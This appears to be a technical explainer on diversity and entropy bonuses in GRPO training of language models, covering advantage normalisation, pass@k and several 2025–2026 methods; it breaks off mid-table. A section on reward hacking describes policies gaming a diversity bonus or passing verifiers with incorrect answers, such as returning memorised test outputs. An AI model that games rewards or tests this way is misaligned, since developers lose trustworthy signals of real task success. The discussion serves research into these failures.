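# How diversity bonuses interact with verifier and human-preference rewards

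## Task rewards, diversity bonuses and group-based training

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it after pretraining to improve a model's mathematics, coding and conversation. It tends to make a model's answers more alike, and many developers counter this with a diversity bonus. The bonus is extra reward, or an extra term in the training objective, for answers or token choices that are varied, rare or novel. The task score and the bonus both affect the model, and the outcome depends on how they combine.

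In this setting the language model is a policy, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Usually every intermediate token gets a reward of zero, and the finished answer gets a single number (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field). The task reward is the part of that number that measures how well the answer does the task.

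### Verifiers and preference models

Task reward can come from a verifier, which is a rule, test suite or model that accepts or rejects an answer. In mathematics it typically compares the final result with a reference solution, and in programming it runs unit tests. The verifier returns 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and training maximises the average score over prompts and sampled answers. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

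Where no such check exists, as with advice or creative writing, developers use a preference reward. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model is trained on these comparisons to give each answer a score s. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + exp(s(b) − s(a))). The score is then used as the reward. Instead of training a separate reward model, some developers use a strong language model to grade the answers.

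Both rewards are proxies. A test suite covers only some inputs, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Yang and colleagues note that language-model judges favour answers for their length or their position in a comparison. A reward model can also give confident but wrong scores to answers unlike those it was trained on. Here, an answer is "accepted" if the verifier passes it and "correct" if it meets the standard the developer had in mind.

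Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked by hand whether correct final answers came from sound reasoning. They took the hardest problems their models could still solve in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and read the reasoning behind every answer with the right final number. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) had at least one accepted answer with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model did for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, a harder competition set, the figures were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. For the remaining problems, every accepted answer came from a lucky guess or a flawed derivation. Because the check counted problems rather than answers, it doesn't give the rate at which answers with unsound reasoning are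 accepted, but it shows that some are accepted even when the verifier compares numbers without error.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of the experiments on diversity bonuses use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

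1. The current policy writes a group of G answers to a prompt.
2. The verifier or reward model scores them, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

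Two mechanisms keep the policy update small. The algorithm stops rewarding further change in a token's probability once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a narrow band around 1. The original version also penalises divergence from a reference model, which keeps the policy near its earlier behaviour. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per prompt and scored them with a reward model, while many later experiments use 0/1 verifier rewards and groups as small as eight.

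Take a group of eight in which the verifier accepts two answers. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If the verifier had accepted only one, that answer would have received +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each. In general, with a share p of the group accepted, an accepted answer gets √((1 − p)/p): the rarer the success, the harder the update pushes it. If all eight answers fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and the prompt contributes no reward signal at all. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

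This calculation makes the advantages independent of the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every score in a group by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores in the group, relative to the spread of those scores.

### Entropy collapse

The standard measure of a policy's variety is its token entropy. At one position in an answer, this is H = −Σ π(v) log π(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary, where π(v) is the probability that v comes next. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Researchers average it over positions and prompts. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in this average early in training, after which the policy hardly varies its answers. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) observed entropy collapse when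 they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose sharply, then levelled off, and ended lower than in a second run where they held entropy near its starting value.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, find that many algorithms in the same family as GRPO also lower entropy as a by-product of training. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trace the cause to how training works with a 0/1 reward. The objective has the same maximum whether the policy spreads its probability over every accepted answer or puts all of it on one, and sampling pushes the policy towards the accepted answers that are already common.

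Suppose a policy gives one valid solution strategy a probability of 30% and another 10%. In a group of eight samples, the first appears 2.4 times on average and the second 0.8 times. Each appearance receives the same advantage, so the common strategy gets three times as much total reinforcement and appears more often in the next group. The rarer strategy is absent from 43% of groups at first, and from 92% once its probability has fallen to 1%. It gets no reinforcement when it isn't sampled. Lochab and colleagues observed this cycle in a toy problem small enough to track every probability. Even when the probabilities started out equal, the policy eventually settled on one arbitrary solution.

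*No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a curve that Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted to training runs, R = −a·exp(H) + b, in which performance R rises as entropy H falls and reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy is zero. The second run by Jin and colleagues is evidence that this curve is not a general law, since accuracy kept rising while entropy stayed roughly where it began. The fit seems to describe training in which nobody controls entropy.

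### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark score averages this over problems. In practice a verifier checks the answers, so published figures measure acceptance by the verifier rather than correctness, and lucky guesses affect them more as k grows.

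Collapse hurts pass@k more than pass@1 because pass@1 can rise when success is concentrated on fewer problems, while a high pass@k requires some chance of solving most of them. If a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@32 is about 97%. If training then raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@32 falls to 50%. Developers need some chance of success on every problem when a program will search through many attempts and keep one that works.

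Real runs show a milder version of this. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on olympiad problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 went from 69.1% to 68.3%, a change small enough that variation between seeds could plausibly explain it. Training therefore improved only the model's reliability. Zhou attributes the lack of improvement in pass@256 to problems the base model solved less than 10% of the time, because their groups often contain no accepted answer and so provide no signal, while updates from easier problems keep changing the shared parameters. This explanation is reasonable, but the breakdown behind it needs checking. The paper's tables count 654 lost problems in this class but only 201 in the whole set, and the paper states no difference in units.

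Yue and colleagues found that base models outperformed their trained counterparts at large k across several model families and tasks. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained counterpart at k = 128. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, found that reinforcement learning did not improve pass@k on 60 competition problems and markedly reduced the variety of final answers. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for three model families, but its method brings in outside solutions through teacher guidance on problems near the edge of the model's ability. Earlier work cited in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that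 preference training also narrows output.

Entropy is only a rough guide to pass@k. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the rank correlation between entropy and pass@64 was +0.59 on one mathematics benchmark and −0.32 on an instruction-following test.

### What the bonuses measure

Developers add a bonus in one of two places to slow this narrowing. A reward-level bonus changes each answer's reward before GRPO normalises it: Rᵢ = rᵢ + λbᵢ, where bᵢ is the answer's diversity score and λ is the bonus weight. An objective-level bonus leaves the rewards unchanged and adds a term to the quantity that training maximises, usually β·H, where H is entropy and β is the entropy coefficient. A gated bonus is a reward-level bonus that applies only to answers the verifier accepts.

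The bonuses also differ in what they count as diversity.

| Quantity measured | Typical form |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | β times the average entropy of the next-token distribution |
| Dissimilarity within the group | bᵢ = average of 1 − similarity(yᵢ, yⱼ) over the other answers yⱼ |
| Surprise | bᵢ = average of −log q(token) over the answer's tokens, with q the current policy or a frozen model |
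| Novelty of internal representations | bᵢ = distance from the model's internal vector for yᵢ to the nearest vector already seen |

Token entropy takes little extra compute, because the model already calculates the probabilities. In Zhou's single control run with a token-entropy bonus, pass@256 rose from 68.4% to 70.8%, while pass@1 fell from 25.0% to 22.9%. A fixed coefficient is hard to choose, because a small one has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise sharply. Varied wording also doesn't guarantee varied ideas. Lochab and colleagues point out that a policy can stay uncertain about individual tokens while its solutions converge.

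Bonuses on dissimilarity try to address that by comparing whole answers. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) does this for mathematical reasoning. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) combines accuracy and diversity as R = δ·R_acc + (1 − δ)·R_div. Under GRPO, this is equivalent to a bonus weight of (1 − δ)/δ, because normalisation removes the overall scale. The diversity term creates differences in groups where every answer has the same accuracy score, which the paper considers an advantage, but in those groups the update rewards only diversity.

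Yang and colleagues describe a surprise-based method, CDE, which rewards an answer's perplexity (the exponential of the surprise score in the table) together with disagreement among several value estimates. They warn that incoherent text also scores as surprising. The closest methods to representation novelty are MERCI and i-MENTOR, from the same survey, which both score whole reasoning sequences with an auxiliary network. MERCI estimates how often the policy has produced similar sequences and penalises repetition. i-MENTOR treats a network's prediction error as a sign of unfamiliarity and gives a bonus only to incorrect sequences, the reverse of a gated bonus.

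A developer can also optimise pass@k directly, without a bonus. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) favour this approach in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, partly because exploration bonuses need careful tuning against the task reward.

### Two kinds of reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning reward through a flaw in how the reward is measured instead of by doing the task. In a well-known example, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for collecting items on the course, so it circled one small area, picked up the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. A diversity bonus is an added reward component, and Yang and colleagues argue that each component a developer adds gives the policy something else to exploit.

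A policy trained with a diversity bonus can hack either the bonus or the task reward, and the two problems need different remedies. It games the bonus by raising its diversity score without finding better or different solutions, for example by rewording one derivation eight ways, drifting into odd vocabulary, or padding its answers where length inflates the score. It exploits the task reward when it produces incorrect answers that the verifier accepts, or answers that a preference model overrates. A standard example is a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

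Gaming raises the bonus while the task reward stays flat or falls, so a developer who logs the two separately can see it. Exploitation raises the task reward itself, so it looks like progress until someone applies an independent check. In GRPO, if one answer in a group of eight wrongly passes the verifier and the rest fail, that answer receives the same +2.65 advantage as a single correct answer would. A diversity bonus may add to that, because an exploit the policy has only just found is novel by most of the measures above.

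A developer who adds a diversity bonus therefore has to decide how much weight it should carry after GRPO normalises the rewards, and at what point it starts to distort the task. It is harder to determine whether the wider search that the bonus encourages also makes the policy more likely to find the verifier's mistakes.

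## What the bonus weight does once rewards are normalised within a group

At a bonus weight of λ = 0.1, the largest possible diversity bonus is a tenth of the raw reward for a correct answer. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the division can remove λ from the result entirely. The bonus's influence after normalisation depends on the rule that combines it with the task reward and on how many answers in the group the verifier accepted.

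### Four ways of combining the rewards

Let r be a 0/1 task reward and b a diversity score between 0 and 1. Developers combine them in four main ways:

- Added to every answer: R = r + λb.
- Gated: R = r + λb for accepted answers, and R = 0 for rejected ones.
- Multiplied: R = r × b.
- Capped: R = r + min(λb, c·r), so the bonus never exceeds a fraction c of the task reward.

Suppose six of the eight answers in a group are accepted. Three are ordinary, with a diversity score of zero, and the other three score 0.6, 0.8 and 1. One of the two rejected answers is ordinary and the other scores 1. With λ = 1 and c = 0.25, the advantages are as follows.

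| Answer | Accepted | b | No bonus | Added to all | Gated | Multiplied | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | 0 | +0.58 | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.75 | +0.31 |
| 4 | yes | 0.6 | +0.58 | +0.72 | +0.78 | +0.75 | +0.81 |
| 5 | yes | 0.8 | +0.58 | +1.07 | +1.06 | +1.25 | +0.81 |
| 6 | yes | 1 | +0.58 | +1.41 | +1.35 | +1.75 | +0.81 |
| 7 | no | 0 | −1.73 | −2.00 | −1.49 | −0.75 | −1.69 |
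| 8 | no | 1 | −1.73 | −0.30 | −1.49 | −0.75 | −1.69 |

Adding the bonus to every answer gives answer 8, which is novel but rejected, the same advantage as the three ordinary accepted answers. Gating the bonus, so that only accepted answers can earn it, removes this tie, although a wrong answer that the verifier accepts by mistake can still earn it. Even with gating, the ordinary accepted answers have an advantage slightly below zero, so the update makes them less likely. At λ = 0.1, however, the gated rule would give them +0.49, close to the +0.58 they get with no bonus, so in this group the weight would have the small effect a developer would expect.

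Multiplying the reward by the diversity bonus gives an ordinary accepted answer the same advantage as a rejected one. A weight on the bonus has no effect under this rule, because it scales every reward in the group equally. Darling, a method for training with preference rewards, multiplies quality by diversity. Another common formula, r(1 + λb), looks like multiplication but is identical to the gated rule when r is 0 or 1.

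The cap keeps all six accepted answers positive. With a 0/1 reward, it also gives rejected answers no bonus, because the cap is a fraction of the reward and their reward is zero. However, answers 4, 5 and 6 all reach the cap, so the reward no longer distinguishes between them. CDE, the perplexity-based method, uses this kind of cap on its bonus.

### Groups where every task reward is equal

Now suppose the verifier accepts all eight answers. Each reward is 1 + λbᵢ, the group's mean is 1 + λ·mean(b), and its standard deviation is λ·std(b). The advantage is therefore

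Aᵢ = λ(bᵢ − mean(b)) / (λ·std(b)) = (bᵢ − mean(b)) / std(b).

Normalising rewards within a group cancels the bonus weight λ. With the diversity scores in the table, the four ordinary answers get advantages of −0.96 and the two most diverse ones get +1.30, whether λ is 1 or 0.001. Capping the bonus doesn't prevent this. With the same cap and λ = 1, four answers receive the maximum bonus and four receive none, so their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively.

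The same algebra applies when the verifier rejects all eight answers in a group and a bonus is added to each one. The update then reinforces the most unusual wrong answers at full strength. Gated, multiplied and capped bonuses give no signal in this case because every reward is zero.

The small constant that implementations add to the denominator weakens the cancellation slightly. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), a study of training with several rewards, sets this constant to 10⁻⁴. If the diversity scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight λ of 0.001 then produces half the full advantage, and a λ of 0.01 produces 91%. A developer can therefore suppress the bonus in these groups by making λ small enough, but how small depends on the constant, which most people never tune.

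How often all the answers in a group get the same task reward depends on the difficulty of the problem. If each answer passes with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem the policy solves 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain only accepted answers. For one it solves 1% of the time, 92% contain only rejected answers. Only the bonus separates the answers in these groups, but normalisation gives advantages the same spread in every group, so these groups can change the policy about as much as any other. The bonus's share of training therefore depends heavily on how many groups have equal task rewards, which the bonus weight λ doesn't control.

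*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) measured the weight's loss of control with a different bonus, a reward for predicting the next observation, while training language-model agents with GRPO. The implementation normalised over every step of every attempt, up to 200 scores at once, which allows much larger advantages than a group of eight does. In three runs with weights spanning a tenfold range, the advantages reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and training collapsed each time. According to the paper's derivation, the weight has a visible effect only when the weighted spread of the bonus is close to the spread of the rest of the reward.

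### The case for restoring a gradient

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* treats this behaviour as a benefit, because these groups would otherwise produce no update. For its mix of accuracy and diversity, weighted δ and 1 − δ, the variance within a group is

Var(R) = δ²Var(R_acc) + (1 − δ)²Var(R_div) + 2δ(1 − δ)Cov(R_acc, R_div).

When every accuracy score is the same, the first and last terms are zero. The remaining term, (1 − δ)²Var(R_div), is positive whenever the answers differ in diversity, so the group produces a gradient again. But δ cancels from the advantages just as λ does, so setting δ to 0.99 instead of 0.9 leaves the update in such a group unchanged.

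The paper compared GRPO with and without the diversity term for four models on six test sets. Accuracy was higher with the term in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and the average gain was about one percentage point. Both declines came from the same 7-billion-parameter model. On a set of questions about public opinion in different countries, pass@5 fell during training without the bonus and rose with it. Average answer length fell from about 850 words to 658, so the policy wasn't raising its score by writing more. The comparison pools all groups, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from groups with equal accuracy.

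The paper also claims that its bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, which conflicts with its variance argument. The proof assumes a step-by-step diversity reward whose total over a complete answer depends only on the prompt. Every answer in a group would then receive the same total, which GRPO would remove by subtracting the group mean, so the bonus could not restore a gradient. The experiments instead used a score built from eight features of the text, such as word variety and sentence length. That score differs between answers, so it can supply a gradient, but it can also change which policy earns the highest reward.

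Restoring the gradient is easier to defend when the verifier accepts every answer. The bonus then favours some accepted answers over others, and it can reinforce a rare method that ordinary GRPO would gradually eliminate. When the verifier rejects every answer, the bonus may keep the policy searching, but it may equally push the policy away from an attempt that was nearly right. The developer can't moderate either effect by lowering the bonus weight.

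### When a gated bonus penalises an ordinary accepted answer

In the table, gating gave ordinary accepted answers a negative advantage even though two answers in the group had failed. The condition for this is simple. Suppose k of G answers are accepted and their mean diversity score is b̄. The accepted answers together earn k(1 + λb̄), so the group's mean reward is k(1 + λb̄)/G. An accepted answer with b = 0 earns 1, and its advantage is negative if

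1 < k(1 + λb̄)/G, or equivalently λb̄ > (G − k)/k.

With four of eight answers accepted, the average bonus would have to exceed 1, the reward for a correct answer. The threshold falls to 1/3 with six accepted and 1/7 with seven. The example had six accepted answers and λb̄ = 0.4, just over the threshold.

The threshold falls as the policy improves. A weight of 0.5 with an average diversity score of 0.4 gives λb̄ = 0.2, which is harmless when half the answers in the group succeed but penalises ordinary answers once seven of eight succeed. Those ordinary answers often come from the policy's most reliable method, so the bonus begins to discourage that method when the method is working best.

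Capping the bonus can prevent accepted answers from getting negative advantages in groups that contain at least one failure. If no bonus exceeds 1/(G − 1), where G is the group size, the average bonus can't exceed the lowest threshold at which this happens. The cap is 1/7 for groups of eight and 1/15 for groups of 16. It doesn't work when every answer is accepted, because advantages must average zero, so answers with below-average diversity always get negative ones.

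### DSDR and its guarantee

*DSDR* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a gated, capped diversity bonus for mathematical reasoning. The diversity score averages two measures, which are how much an answer differs in meaning from the rest of its group, based on vectors from a separate text encoder, and the share of its formulas that no other answer in the group contains. The method clips this score at a maximum, multiplies it by λ and adds it only to the rewards of accepted answers. A separate entropy term, also restricted to accepted answers, gives more weight to the most distinctive ones.

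A small enough bonus weight provably preserves correctness. Let J* be the highest accuracy any available policy can reach, and assume that every less accurate policy falls short of it by at least Δ. Suppose the bonus has weight λ and a value between 0 and M. A less accurate policy then scores at most J* − Δ + λM on the combined objective, while the most accurate policy scores at least J*. So if λ < Δ/M, every policy that maximises the combined objective has accuracy J*.

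Wan and colleagues state this result for the entropy term, but word it for any bounded term. The same reasoning covers the clipped bonus, which is also bounded. For the bonus specifically, they prove only that the advantages are not all zero when accepted answers have different diversity scores.

The proof's weak point is the gap Δ. According to the paper, this gap commonly exists when a restricted set of policies can reach only certain separate accuracy values. A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so training can usually change its accuracy by an arbitrarily small amount. The gap is then zero, and no positive weight satisfies the condition. In that case the proof can't guarantee that a bonus preserves accuracy, though it may still do so.

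A gate would be enough to protect accuracy if the policy could choose finished answers freely, because every accepted answer earns at least 1 and every rejected one earns 0. In practice the policy chooses a method and sometimes makes mistakes carrying it out. Suppose its usual method passes the verifier 90% of the time and has b = 0, while a novel method passes 70% of the time and has b = 1. At λ = 0.5, the usual method earns 0.9 on average and the novel one 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so a policy that maximises this reward gives up 20 percentage points of accuracy. The novel method earns more at any λ above 0.29. If every answer received the bonus, the threshold would be 0.2, so the gate helps only a little.

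Even a much smaller weight may not protect accuracy under GRPO, because the proof concerns average reward and the algorithm trains on normalised advantages. For example, with λ = 0.001, a policy might choose equally often between a usual method that passes 95% of the time and a novel one that passes 80%. The usual method earns far more on average, because λ is well below the 0.15 difference in accuracy. But 34% of groups of eight contain only accepted answers, and in those groups λ cancels and the novel method gets the positive advantages. Averaged over all groups, the novel method's answers receive a total advantage of +1.27 per group from the all-accepted groups and −0.68 from the mixed ones, ignoring the small constant in the denominator. The net is +0.59, so the update moves the policy towards the less accurate method. If the diversity score measures rarity within the group, the movement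 slows as the novel method becomes common.

This calculation shows a possible effect, but the diversity bonus improved accuracy in DSDR's own experiments. Wan and colleagues tried weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The smallest worked best, while the larger ones made results more variable without consistent gains. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged over 16 attempts and five benchmarks was 36.8% for the full method, against 31.4% without the diversity bonus. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 46.8% and 43.8%.

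A bonus of at most 0.001 barely changes the advantages in a group with both accepted and rejected answers, so most of its direct effect must come from groups in which every answer was accepted. The comparison may overstate that effect, because the entropy term uses the same diversity scores to distribute its weight. Still, the results suggest that a gradient from all-accepted groups can help when the alternatives are reliable.

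### Dropping the standard deviation

One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that does this. In an all-accepted group the advantage becomes λ(bᵢ − mean(b)), so a weight of 0.001 now has a tiny effect. The expected update now follows the difference in average reward, so in the example with the 95% and 80% methods it again favours the more accurate one.

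The division is useful because it limits the influence of extreme rewards. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a study of penalties for detected reward hacking, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that however extreme one answer's reward becomes, its normalised advantage stays below (G − 1)/√G in size, or about 2.5 for a group of eight. (They use a slightly different standard deviation from the one in the earlier examples.) The advantages of the other seven answers all approach about 0.35, with the opposite sign. A huge diversity bonus on one answer would therefore leave accepted and rejected answers in the rest of the group with almost the same advantage. Without the division, the bonus's effect on the update has no limit, so the developer has to clip the bonus.

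Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report a second drawback of not dividing by the standard deviation in *GDPO*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, ordinary GRPO formatted its output correctly 76% of the time, compared with 0% for the version without that division. Accuracy was similar, at 30.2% and 29.3%.

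A plausible explanation is that the division enlarges small differences in groups where only the format varies. Without it, those groups have little influence compared with groups that vary in correctness. A small diversity bonus could lose its influence in the same way, so removing the division makes λ meaningful, but the developer has to set it high enough to affect training.

DAPO, another variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, filters out groups in which all the rewards are equal. Applying this filter to the task reward removes the groups where λ cancels, but applying it after adding the bonus would keep them, because the diversity scores make the rewards unequal.

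### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues propose group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), which keeps the standard deviation but calculates it for each reward separately. For a task reward and a diversity bonus, the steps are:

1. Normalise the task rewards within the group to get A_task.
2. Normalise the diversity scores within the group to get A_div.
3. Add them as A_task + λA_div.
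4. Normalise the sums across the whole training batch.

When each reward is normalised separately within a group, a reward that is the same for every answer adds zero to the summed advantage. If the verifier accepts every answer, the sum is λA_div, so at λ = 0.1 the advantages are a tenth the size of A_div. Normalising across the batch then rescales all groups by the same factor, which preserves this proportion.

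In the six-accepted example with a gated bonus, an ordinary accepted answer gets −0.17 at λ = 1 and +0.20 at λ = 0.5, before the batch step. Ordinary answers can still be penalised, but the developer can adjust the penalty by changing λ. However, separate normalisation gives trivial differences in diversity the same spread as large ones. Eight nearly identical answers whose scores differ by 0.01 can produce the same A_div as eight distinct solutions.

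Liu and colleagues started from a related problem, which is that GRPO loses information when it normalises a sum of rewards. When two answers are each scored on two 0/1 rewards, total scores of (0, 1) and (0, 2) produce identical advantages, even though the second answer met one requirement in the first case and both in the second. Their method, GDPO, gives a signal twice as strong in the second case.

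On the tool-calling task, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy against 30.2% for GRPO, and 80.7% correct formatting against 76.3%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's gains were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in formatting. Another experiment trained models on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.1% with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO, but GRPO was slightly ahead on two of the other four benchmarks. The paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is therefore a little too strong, although most of its comparisons favour GDPO.

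Restoring the weight mathematically gave only partial control over behaviour. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME hardly changed with either algorithm. It rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to the length objective being easier than correctness. The smaller model they tracked reached the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness briefly fell.

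Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. GDPO's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this gating, changes in the reward's weight had a steadier effect. Diversity, like brevity, is easier to increase than correctness, so a similar result seems likely for a diversity bonus, but these experiments didn't include one.

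*Two is better than one* (2026) found further evidence against summing rewards before normalising them. It trained without reference answers, using one reward for agreement among sampled answers and another for the model's own confidence. When it summed the two first, accuracy fell and the confidence reward contributed about ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward. It instead adopted a method that normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does.

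Normalising the rewards separately doesn't make them independent. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* points out that positively correlated rewards still increase each other's influence on the total. A gated bonus is usually correlated with the task reward, because only accepted answers receive it. In the six-accepted example the correlation is 0.43, and at λ = 1 a rejected answer gets −2.48, compared with −1.73 from the task reward alone. So part of what looks like a diversity bonus is an extra reward for being accepted.

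*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) also normalises the main and auxiliary rewards separately, but combines them so that the auxiliary reward can't reverse the sign set by the main one. It then centres and rescales the result within the group. Diversity therefore can't lift an answer that the main reward disfavours above one that it favours. Centring can still change the sign of an advantage, so training may make an ordinary accepted answer less likely even though it ranks above every rejected one.

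## Token-entropy bonuses and why one coefficient does not fit every task

An entropy bonus goes into the training objective instead of the reward, so GRPO's normalisation can't cancel its coefficient β the way it can cancel λ. But no single β works for every task, because the right value depends on how many answers a task allows and how many of them are correct. A value that has no effect on one task can turn the policy's output into noise on another.

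### The best policy under an entropy bonus

The effect of β is easiest to calculate when the bonus covers the entropy of whole answers. The policy then maximises expected reward plus β times entropy:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log π(y),

where both sums run over every possible answer y. The probabilities must add up to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier μ imposes this constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

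r(y) − β(log π(y) + 1) − μ = 0.

So log π(y) equals r(y)/β plus a constant, and the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β).

With a 0/1 reward and a verifier that makes no mistakes, each correct answer is exp(1/β) times as likely as each wrong one. The correct answers are all equally likely, so the policy no longer settles on one arbitrary solution. But the wrong answers are equally likely too, whether they contain a single slip or are gibberish, and there are usually far more of them. With M correct answers and N wrong ones, the correct answers together have probability

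M·exp(1/β) / (M·exp(1/β) + N).

Suppose a problem has one correct answer and a million wrong ones. At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, and the correct answer gets about 2% of the probability. At β = 0.05, exp(1/β) is about 485 million, and the correct answer gets 99.8%. If the problem had 1,000 correct answers, they would share about 96% even at β = 0.1.

The change from mostly correct to mostly wrong answers is abrupt. In the problem with one correct answer, the probability of a correct answer drops from 95% to 21% as β rises from 0.06 to 0.08. The probability is 50% when β = 1/ln(N/M), which is 0.072 for this problem and 0.145 for the problem with 1,000 correct answers.

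Longer answers lower this threshold because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. If the policy has two plausible tokens at every position and only one sequence is correct, the threshold is about 0.014 for 100-token answers and 0.0014 for 1,000-token answers.

### How the per-token bonus differs

Developers can't sum over every possible answer, so they calculate the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position of the sampled answers. These entropies add up, on average, to the entropy of the whole answer. Many implementations average them over positions instead, but GRPO usually averages the reward's contribution over tokens too, so the balance between the entropy bonus and the reward stays the same.

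The gradient differs more. A token early in an answer affects how much choice the policy has later, and the full gradient would credit the token for that effect. The usual per-token gradient omits this credit and only flattens the distribution at each position. It therefore encourages uncertainty over individual tokens without specifically favoring openings that lead to several distinct solutions.

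Normalisation also changes β's effective size, though it can't cancel β. GRPO divides the task reward by the group's standard deviation but leaves the entropy term alone, so in units of the original reward the coefficient is roughly β times that standard deviation. This is 0.5β when half the answers are accepted and 0.3β when 90% are. In a group where every answer gets the same reward, the entropy term acts alone unless the developer discards the group. Hwang and Hwang (2026) likewise point out in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that the effective coefficients of entropy terms and of penalties for divergence from a reference model change as the policy does.

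The optimum describes where training would end if it ran long enough with a policy that could represent any distribution. Real training starts from a pretrained model that already gives gibberish almost no probability, and it stops early. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why β is hard to transfer than for choosing its value.

### The same coefficient on different tasks

In *Magistral*, a report on the company Mistral's first reasoning models, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe training a 3-billion-parameter model on two datasets with the same entropy coefficient. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the dataset contained only mathematics, but it exploded when the dataset mixed mathematics and programming.

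The report doesn't explain the difference. One possibility is that programs contain many tokens, such as variable names and comments, that can vary without affecting the tests, so extra randomness there may barely reduce the reward. Another is that a program had to pass every test to earn the correctness reward, which could have made successes rarer and weakened the task reward's effect on the policy. The evidence is one entropy curve per dataset, and the report doesn't state the coefficient or compare the resulting accuracy. Still, it shows that a coefficient can be too weak for one dataset and too strong for another with the same model.

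In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that the direction of the effect can also change between tasks. They trained models with ordinary GRPO, with an entropy bonus, and with an entropy penalty, which rewards the policy for being more certain. They used two tasks: Countdown, in which the policy must combine three or four given integers to reach a target, and MATH500, a set of competition problems. The bonus did better than ordinary GRPO on Countdown and worse on MATH500, while the penalty did the reverse.

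They attribute this to what they call solution multiplicity, the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem. They estimated it on 200 problems from each of four tasks and compared it with the effect of the bonus on pass@8. (Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth.)

| Task | Distinct correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 with an entropy bonus |
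|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
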